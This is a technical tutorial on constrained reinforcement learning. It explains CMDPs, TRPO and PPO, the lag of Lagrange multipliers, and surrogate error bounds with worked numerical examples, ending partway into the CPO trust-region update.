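# Trust-region, projection and barrier methods for constrained reinforcement learning

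## The problem: raising reward while expected cost stays under a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, the cost, under a fixed limit. The agent acts in an environment, observes the results and shifts towards the actions that worked well. The reward measures success at the task, while the cost measures something the designers want little of, such as collisions or wear on a robot's joints.

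Instead of setting a limit, a designer could multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but the weight is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a weight of 1 the robot incurred very large costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to collect any reward. A limit is easier to set because the designer only has to decide how much cost is tolerable, and the algorithm then has to find a weight that meets the limit.

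The limit may also matter during training, because an agent that learns on real hardware incurs the cost of every policy it tries. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having any. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind that release, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for such problems.

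### Policies, returns and advantages

The Goal task from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated safety tasks, serves as an example throughout. A small robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it arrives. The robot earns a bonus at each goal and, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes, smaller rewards for moving closer. The first level with any danger, described in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, has eight hazards, which are areas that incur cost when the robot enters them. Each run of the task, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that each step inside a hazard costs 1. *ROSARL* (2023) sets the limit for this task at 25, following Ray and colleagues, so the robot may spend on average up to 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards.

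Leaving the cost aside for a moment, the mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$ (here the robot's speed and its sensor readings);
- a set of actions $A$ (motor commands);
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$;
- a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability of that move;
- a distribution $\mu$ of starting states.

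"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$.

The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the runs that the policy produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

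Three further functions break this total down by state and action. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy. Their difference is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, and the policy cuts across one time in three and drives round otherwise. If the action value is 12 for cutting across and 9 for driving round, the state's value is 10, so the advantages are +2 for cutting across and −1 for driving round.

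The policy also determines which states the robot reaches at all. The discounted state distribution,

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\big[\rho_0(s) + \gamma\rho_1(s) + \gamma^2\rho_2(s) + \cdots\big],$$

where $\rho_t(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. A new policy visits different states from the old one, and this is the main reason why its reward and cost are hard to predict from old data.

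### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the MDP a cost function $C(s,a,s')$ and a cost limit $d$. There may be several of each, but one is enough here. Expected cost has the same form as expected return, $J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C_0 + \gamma C_1 + \gamma^2 C_2 + \cdots]$ with $C_t$ the cost at step $t$, and the cost has its own value function and its own advantage $A_C^\pi$. The problem is then

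$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the condition is called feasible. Its slack is $d - J_C(\pi)$, which is negative when the policy exceeds the limit.

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes. A robot that spends no steps in hazards in half of its episodes and 50 steps in the other half meets a limit of 25 exactly, even though half of its episodes reach twice the limit. If every episode must be safe, the problem needs a different formulation.

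Discounting is easier to overlook. The equations discount the cost, but benchmarks usually report the undiscounted total per episode. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines its CMDP with a discount factor but calls a policy safe when its undiscounted episodic cost stays below 25. If the cost is spread evenly over the episode and $\gamma = 0.99$, an undiscounted total of 25 corresponds to a discounted total of only 2.5. An implementer who applies the limit of 25 to the discounted total therefore sets a limit about ten times looser than the benchmark's. Timing also matters, since 25 hazard steps at the very start of an episode have a discounted cost of about 22, while the same 25 steps at the very end have almost none.

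### Keeping each update small: TRPO and PPO

Most methods in this field modify one of two standard algorithms for the problem without a cost, and both algorithms grew out of the policy gradient. The agent runs its current policy, estimates the advantage $\hat A$ of each action it took, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat A(s,a)\right].$$

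A policy-gradient update raises the probability of actions that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest. The gradient gives the direction of the update but not how far the policy can safely move. The data were collected with the old policy, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that taking many gradient steps on the same data, with no limit on how far the policy moved, gave an average score of −0.39 over seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

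The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between two probability distributions, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If a policy turns left 50% of the time, changing that to 57% gives a KL divergence of about 0.01, and changing it to 60% gives about 0.02.

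Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced, sets a ceiling $\delta$ on this distance. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_k}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right]\le\delta.$$

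The objective is a surrogate that estimates the new policy's gain in reward using data from the old policy, $\pi_k$. It weights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies, which corrects for the change in action choices. It does not correct for the new policy visiting different states, so it is reliable only near $\pi_k$. The trust region is the set of policies whose divergence from $\pi_k$ stays within a set limit.

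To compute the step, TRPO approximates the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. The quadratic approximation uses a matrix of second derivatives, the Fisher information matrix, which is too large to invert for a neural network. TRPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors, and then searches along the resulting direction for a step that improves the surrogate and stays within the KL limit on the sampled data. Schulman and colleagues set this limit to $\delta = 0.01$ in all their experiments.

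TRPO follows the theory behind it only loosely. The proof is for a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state, with a coefficient so large that the steps would be tiny. TRPO instead puts a hard limit on the average KL divergence. The theory also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. The hard limit worked better than a fixed penalty weight, which handled the two easier control tasks but failed to produce hopping or walking gaits that moved forward.

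Proximal policy optimization (PPO) seeks the same restraint with gradients alone, which makes it a first-order method. Writing $r$ for the ratio of new to old probability of an action, it maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\big(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\right],$$

where clipping holds $r$ between 0.8 and 1.2 if $\epsilon = 0.2$. Take the action with advantage +2. At a ratio of 1.5 the unclipped term is 3 and the clipped term 2.4, so the objective counts 2.4 and offers nothing for pushing the ratio past 1.2. If the advantage were −2 at the same ratio, the terms would be −3 and −2.4. The minimum keeps the −3, and the gradient still pulls the mistaken increase back. In the comparison that gave −0.39 for no restraint, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best of the settings that the authors tried. Clipping removes an incentive and sets no ceiling, so a PPO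 update can still move the policy further than intended. Some implementations therefore also stop an update early when the measured KL divergence grows too large.

### The Lagrange multiplier and its lag

The oldest way to bring the cost limit into such an algorithm is Lagrangian relaxation. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

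where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on the cost that the algorithm learns alongside the policy. After each batch of data the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

with a step size $\eta$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price, which rises while the cost is over budget and can fall when the policy is comfortably under it. The change to the code is small: TRPO or PPO runs as before on the combined advantage $A^\pi - \lambda A_C^\pi$. In the example of the hazard, give cutting across a cost advantage of +2 and driving round one of −1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined advantages are +1 and −0.5, and the robot learns to cut across. At $\lambda = 2$ they are −2 and +1, and it learns to drive round.

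The multiplier adds up past violations, so it reaches the right value only after the violations have happened. To illustrate the delay, suppose each policy update changes the cost by $10(1-\lambda)$, so that a multiplier of 1 holds the cost steady, and the cost cannot fall below zero. Training starts at the limit of 25 with a multiplier of zero and $\eta = 0.01$.

| Update | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
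|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 25 | 45 | 61 | 66 | 55 | 29 | 13 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 2.13 | 2.61 | 2.65 | 2.53 |

Ten policies in a row exceed the limit. The cost stops rising only when the multiplier passes 1, and the multiplier peaks just as the cost drops under the limit, when a large penalty is no longer needed. The cost then stays at zero for eight policies while the multiplier slowly falls, and the robot gives up reward for no benefit.

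Real training runs show the same pattern. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) plotted cost and multiplier for a simulated four-legged robot and found the two curves a quarter of a cycle apart. They explain this by treating the multiplier as an integral controller, a regulator that reacts to accumulated error and overshoots when badly tuned. Their equations for learning with a multiplier describe an oscillator whose frequency depends on the multiplier's step size. Slowing the multiplier does not solve the problem because violations then last longer, yet the convergence proofs for these methods rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy.

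Achiam and colleagues saw the cost spike in their circle task at about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier could not adjust fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in their simpler tasks but substantially reduced reward. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still treats the multiplier's slow response, or "dual-lag" effect, as a main weakness of Lagrangian methods.

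Stooke and colleagues reduced the oscillations by adding two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) reports similar damping for constrained problems more generally. In the toy model, adding 0.03 times the current excess cost to the multiplier lowers the peak from 66 to 47, but nine policies still break the limit before the cost comes back under it. Stooke and colleagues also note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as or better than constrained policy optimization (CPO), the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues, in Ray and colleagues' comparison.

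### Three promises a method can make

Claims that a method "satisfies the constraint" can mean quite different things.

**Final feasibility** means that the policy at the end of training meets the limit. Lagrangian methods guarantee this if training converges. Final feasibility is enough when all the training happens in a simulator and simulated crashes do no harm.

**Feasibility throughout training** means that every policy produced during training meets the limit, not only the final one. Stooke and colleagues write it as $J_C(\pi_m)\le d$ for every $m$ from 0 to the current update $k$. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs something close to this. The condition includes the starting policy, and a freshly initialised network may well break the limit.

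**Bounded violation per update** means that a single update can exceed the limit by at most an amount that the method's theory gives in advance. CPO has such a bound. It is measured from the limit $d$, not from the previous policy's cost, so violations do not accumulate across updates, provided that each update finds a step whose predicted cost is within the limit. Such a step always exists when the current policy is feasible, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies the condition. However, the bound can be very loose. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows an excess of 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage in any state.

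All three guarantees concern expected cost, and the theory behind them usually assumes this cost is known exactly. In practice, algorithms estimate it from a limited number of episodes, so a policy with an estimated cost of 24 may have a true cost of 27.

The table compares the main families of methods by what they need at the start and the guarantees they provide. A cost critic is a second value network that predicts future cost, and the algorithm uses its predictions to estimate cost advantages. A baseline policy is a known feasible policy that the method uses to derive its safety condition.

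| Family | Needs at the start | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian multiplier | Cost critic | Final feasibility, if training converges |
| Trust-region step under a cost limit (CPO) | Cost critic, feasible policy | Bounded violation per update |
| Reward step, then projection (PCPO) | Cost critic; a feasible policy gives the tighter bound | Bounded violation per update |
| Exact penalty or switching (P3O, CRPO) | Cost critic; a penalty weight or a tolerance | Final feasibility, approximately |
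| Logarithmic barrier (IPO) | Cost critic, feasible policy | Feasibility throughout training, if the estimates are accurate |
| Limit built into the trust region (C-TRPO, C3PO) | Cost critic, feasible policy | Feasibility throughout training in the exact form, approximate in practice |
| Lyapunov functions | Cost critic, feasible baseline policy | Feasibility throughout training in the exact form, approximate in practice |

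## Predicting what a changed policy will cost

An algorithm that enforces a cost limit during training has to estimate what a new policy will cost before running it, and at that point it has data only from the old policy. The estimate starts from an exact formula, the performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

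The right-hand side averages the old policy's cost advantages over the states and actions of the new policy. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns this per-step average into a discounted total. The identity holds because we can switch from the old policy to the new one a step at a time. Each advantage is the change in expected cost when the new policy chooses one more action before the old policy takes over, and these changes add up to the total difference in cost between the two policies. The same identity holds for reward.

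The difficulty is the distribution $d^{\pi'}$. To sample the new policy's states, the algorithm would have to run the new policy, which is exactly what it wants to avoid doing blindly. The surrogate, which has the same form as TRPO's for reward, therefore reweights the old policy's actions and keeps its states:

$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

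The robot that cuts across a hazard one time in three has cost advantages of +2 for cutting across and −1 for driving round. If the new policy cuts across half the time, the probability ratios are 1.5 and 0.75, and the average cost advantage in that state rises from 0 to 0.5. If the old policy spends 1% of its discounted time in such states and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the predicted cost rises by 0.01 × 0.5 / (1 − γ) = 0.5.

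### When the prediction fails

A second example is simple enough that we can calculate the true cost and compare the prediction with it. A robot on open floor enters a hazard with probability 0.01 at each step. Once inside, it stays with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves. Each step inside costs 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the robot starts on open floor. The expected discounted cost is then 1.92, and the robot spends 1.9% of its discounted time in hazards. Staying rather than leaving adds 1.92 to the expected cost, so the cost advantages inside a hazard are +0.96 for staying and −0.96 for leaving.

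Suppose an update changes only the probability of staying. The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the new cost, which the next part explains.

| New probability of staying | Predicted cost | True cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 0.65 | 2.48 | 2.70 | 18.9 |
| 0.90 | 3.40 | 8.33 | 120.5 |

For the smallest change, the prediction is correct to two decimal places. At 0.65, the predicted cost is just under 2.5, the discounted equivalent of the usual limit of 25, but the true cost exceeds that limit. At 0.90, the surrogate predicts less than a quarter of the increase, because it still uses the old policy's 1.9% of discounted time in hazards, while the new policy spends 8.3% there.

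A trust region would have allowed this last update. Its average KL divergence is about 0.007, below the common limit of 0.01, because the policy changed only in states that the old policy rarely visited.

### A bound on the error

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the surrogate can be wrong. If $\tilde J_C(\pi')$ is the cost that the surrogate predicts for the new policy, the true cost satisfies

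$$J_C(\pi') \le \tilde J_C(\pi') + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]\cdot\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the surrogate's prediction, and the second is the largest possible error. The error term has two new quantities:

- The total variation distance $D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]$ measures how much the policies differ in state $s$. To compute it, take the absolute change in each action's probability, add these up and halve the result. It runs from 0 to 1, and a change from 0.5 to 0.9 in the probability of staying gives 0.4.
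- $\epsilon_C = \max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]\big|$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. In the example with 0.90 it is 0.77.

For reward, the same expression with a minus sign before the error term gives a lower bound.

The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract the surrogate from the exact identity. The remainder is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big)\bar A(s)$, where $\bar A(s)$ is the new policy's average cost advantage in state $s$.
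2. Replace $\bar A(s)$ by its largest size, $\epsilon_C$. The error is then at most $\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\sum_s|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)|$.
3. Bound how far the state distributions can drift apart. In any state, the policies' next-state probabilities differ by no more than their action probabilities do. Each difference can affect every later state, with weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ that add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The sum in step 2 is therefore at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]$.

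One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ thus comes from adding up costs over time and the other from the drift in states.

The main improvement over earlier work is the average in step 3. The older bound behind TRPO, restated in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a penalty of $\frac{2\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ times the square of the largest total variation distance in any state, where $\xi$ is the largest advantage. An algorithm can estimate an average over the old policy's states from data it already has, but no finite sample can confirm a maximum over all states. Although the newer bound does not square the distance, its error term also shrinks quadratically as the policy moves back towards the old one, because $\epsilon_C$ shrinks too. In the table, the error term falls from 117 to 16 when the change in the probability of staying falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

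Achiam and colleagues also show that the theorem holds with any function of the state in place of the old policy's value function. With the new policy's value function the error is zero, but computing that function for every candidate policy takes too much computation. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) extends the bound to generalized advantage estimation, the smoothed estimate of advantages that most implementations use.

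Trust-region methods limit KL divergence, so the bound needs a conversion. Pinsker's inequality states that $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ for any two distributions. Jensen's inequality then moves the average inside the square root:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]}.$$

Pinsker's inequality can be nearly exact. For the earlier change from 50% to 57%, the bound and the actual total variation distance are both 0.07 to two decimal places. The second step gives a looser bound when the change is concentrated in rare states. In the example with 0.90, the average total variation distance is 0.008 but the converted value is 0.059. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) points out that any divergence at least as large as the average KL divergence can be used in its place.

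### What a trust-region step guarantees

Suppose that an algorithm maximises the reward surrogate, keeps the predicted cost at or under $d$, and keeps the average KL divergence at or under $\delta$. If the current policy is feasible, leaving it unchanged satisfies both conditions and has a predicted gain of zero. The chosen policy therefore has a predicted gain of at least zero, and only the error term can make the true reward fall. The worst fall is

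$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the reward counterpart of $\epsilon_C$. The predicted cost is at most $d$, so the worst violation follows in the same way:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$, $\sqrt{2\delta}$ is 0.141, and the permitted violation is $0.141 \times 0.99 / 0.0001 \approx 1{,}400$, as in the previous section. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so every policy satisfies the bound, including one that never leaves the hazard.

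The next table repeats the calculation for other discount factors. Its last column gives the trust region that would guarantee a violation of at most 1.

| $\gamma$ | Violation allowed at $\delta = 0.01$ | Largest possible cost | $\delta$ for a violation of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 10 | $6\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| 0.995 | 5,600 | 200 | $3\times10^{-10}$ |
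| 0.999 | 141,000 | 1,000 | $5\times10^{-13}$ |

A $\delta$ of $5\times10^{-9}$ would let the robot change a 50% probability to about 50.005%, so training would hardly progress. The bound is this loose because it covers a very unlucky case, in which the new policy's deviations lead to states the old policy never visits, the agent stays in such states for the rest of the run, and each has the largest possible cost advantage. In most tasks, an agent that takes an unusual action soon returns to familiar states.

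The bound justifies the form of the algorithm, because the error vanishes when the two policies coincide and the surrogate is therefore reliable for small enough steps. It also gives a theoretical reason for TRPO's limit on the average KL divergence. It does not help in choosing $\delta$, which comes from experiments. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound would have allowed a violation of 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$, but CPO followed the cost limit almost exactly in the two simplest tasks that Achiam and colleagues tried.

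### The update with an exact guarantee

It is possible to build the error terms into the update itself. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the algorithm then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \alpha_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \tilde J_C(\pi) + \beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)} \le d,$$

where $\tilde J_C(\pi)$ is again the predicted cost and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence over the old policy's states. The bound gives the coefficients $\alpha_k = \sqrt{2}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and $\beta_k = \sqrt{2}\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the first policy is feasible and the advantages are exact, every later policy meets the limit and earns at least as much reward as the one before.

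However, at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = \epsilon_C = 1$, $\alpha_k$ is 140 and $\beta_k$ is 14,000. A policy with a slack of 1 whose predicted cost stays the same can move only until 14,000 times the square root of the divergence reaches 1, again at a divergence of $5\times10^{-9}$.

The penalty in the objective can be even more restrictive. The exact $\epsilon$ depends on the new policy and is a maximum over all states, which *Align and Filter* (2026) describes as challenging to evaluate. A safe fixed substitute is the largest advantage of any action in any state. With that value, the predicted gain is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$, and the penalty is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that bound, or 99 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. For any $\gamma$ above 0.5, the penalty therefore outweighs any predicted gain, and the objective is maximized by leaving the policy unchanged. CPO drops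 both penalties and limits the divergence instead, which permits useful steps but gives up the exact guarantee.

### Long-run average cost

For a robot that works continuously, the average cost per step may matter more than a discounted total. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, argue that discounting encourages policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Multiplying a discounted cost by $1-\gamma$ gives a per-step average, which approaches the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, proved that the discounted bounds become infinitely loose in this limit. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$, the bound allows an excess per step of 14 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 141 for $\gamma = 0.999$, although a step can cost at most 1.

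The identity itself carries over. The difference in average cost equals the new policy's average of $\bar A_C^{\pi}$, a cost advantage that measures costs relative to the old policy's long-run average. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears, and the drift in states needs a different bound. Zhang and Ross use Kemeny's constant $\kappa$, the average number of steps that the agent needs to reach a state drawn at random according to how often the policy visits it. This number is the same from every starting state, and it is small when the agent can get quickly from anywhere to anywhere. Applied to cost, their bound is

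$$\bar J_C(\pi') - \bar J_C(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \bar d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[\bar A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big] + 2(\kappa^*-1)\,\bar\epsilon_C\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \bar d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],$$

where $\bar J_C$ is the average cost per step, $\bar d^{\pi}$ is the long-run share of time in each state, $\bar\epsilon_C$ is the largest average advantage as before, and $\kappa^*$ is the largest Kemeny constant of any policy.

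Agnihotri and colleagues built a constrained trust-region algorithm, ACPO, on a bound of this kind. They replace $\kappa^*-1$ by $\sigma^* = \max(1-\lambda)^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ ranges over the eigenvalues, other than 1, of the policies' transition matrices. They present the result as tighter, but it fails in the hazard example. Suppose that no policy can stay in the hazard with a probability above 0.90. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.90 raises the long-run cost per 1,000 steps from 20 to 91. With Kemeny's constant, $\kappa^*-1$ is 9.1 and the upper bound on the cost is 147, which is correct and useful. In the ACPO version, $\sigma^*$ is only 3.0 and the upper bound is 72, which is below the true cost. The version with Kemeny's constant is therefore safer.

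For a trust-region step, the ACPO paper bounds the excess average cost by $\sqrt{2(\delta+V_{max})}\,\sigma\,\bar\epsilon_C$, where $\sigma$ is the new policy's value of this factor. The term $V_{max}$ is zero if the current policy is feasible and otherwise grows with the square of its violation. The bound no longer depends on a discount factor, but it is still loose. With the larger factor of 9.1, it allows an excess of 1.0 per step in the example at $\delta = 0.01$, and 0.10 at $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the value used in the ACPO experiments.

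In those experiments, on a task where a four-legged robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, ACPO earned 41% more average reward than CPO trained with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$. This supports optimising the average directly, but it does not test the bound.

### Tighter bounds and their limits

In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) connected the discounted and average cases by replacing the $1/(1-\gamma)$ that comes from the drift in states with an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how long a disturbance to the state distribution persists under the new policy. Their per-step bound stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and they proved that no smaller constant works in the average case. In the hazard example with 0.90, the coefficient is 8.4 instead of 100, and the upper bound on the new cost falls from 120.5 to 13.3, against a true cost of 8.33.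 With 0.65, the bound falls from 18.9 to 2.93, against a true cost of 2.70.

Much of the looseness therefore comes from ignoring how quickly the agent returns to familiar states. To account for this speed, an algorithm needs the new policy's transition probabilities, which are unknown in a typical robot task. The proofs also assume finitely many states, and *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the finite-state bounds are not valid for infinite state spaces.

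More recent bounds improve parts of the formula. *Reflective Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a surrogate that covers several successive actions. With $k$ steps, its error contains the factor $(\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma))^{k+1}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the policies. At $\gamma = 0.99$, extra steps reduce this factor if $\Delta$ is below about 0.01 and increase it if $\Delta$ is larger.

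The error also grows with the square of the horizon when episodes have a fixed length. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives matching results for this setting and the discounted one. The constant multiplying the square root of the step size is about $28{,}000\,\epsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about $816{,}000\,\epsilon$ for an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps.

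*Flow-DPPO* (2026) derives a bound for flow-matching models, which generate data from noise in $K$ steps. Because the total variation distance can never exceed 1, the bound grows with $K$ instead of $K^2$. It is tighter than the quadratic bound for large updates or long horizons, but looser for small changes. A cruder use of the same fact, in step 2 of the proof above, caps the surrogate's error at $2\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$, the cap is 200 rather than 1,400, which is still twice the largest possible cost.

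*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives worst-case bounds on constraint violation for a method based on Cantelli's inequality, which uses a random quantity's variance to limit the probability that it far exceeds its mean. The bounds still contain the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ and, like those for CPO, leave out the error from estimating costs and advantages with a limited number of runs.

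## Taking a trust-region step under a cost limit (CPO)

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) combines the cost surrogate with TRPO's trust region. Among the policies close to the current one, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \tilde J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

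As before, $\tilde J_C(\pi)$ is the cost that the surrogate predicts from the old policy's data. The worst-case bound of the previous section applies to an exact solution of this problem. For a neural network, an exact solution takes too much computation, so Achiam and colleagues solve a simplified version and then check the result against the original surrogates. One update runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
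2. Estimate the reward and cost advantages with two critics.
3. Compute the reward gradient $g$, the cost gradient $b$ and the excess cost $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, which is the slack with its sign reversed.
4. Compute $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ approximately, where $H$ is the Fisher matrix.
5. Solve a problem with two unknowns and form the step from its solution.
6. Shorten the step until the surrogates and the KL divergence, measured on the batch, pass a test.
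7. Refit the critics, discard the batch and start again.

### The simplified problem

For a small change $x$ in the parameters, the reward and cost surrogates are almost linear, so their gradients are enough to describe them. The KL divergence needs a second-order term, because both its value and its gradient are zero at the current policy. The simplified problem is a small quadratic program:

$$\max_x\ g^T x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^T x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,x^T H x \le \delta.$$

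The Fisher matrix $H = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^T\big]$ measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to a parameter change in each direction. Suppose a policy cuts across a hazard with probability $p$, and its only parameter is the log-odds of doing so. Then $H = p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. With $\delta = 0.02$, the log-odds can change by up to 0.4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 2.0 at $p = 0.01$, because the same parameter change has less effect on the probability of a rare action.

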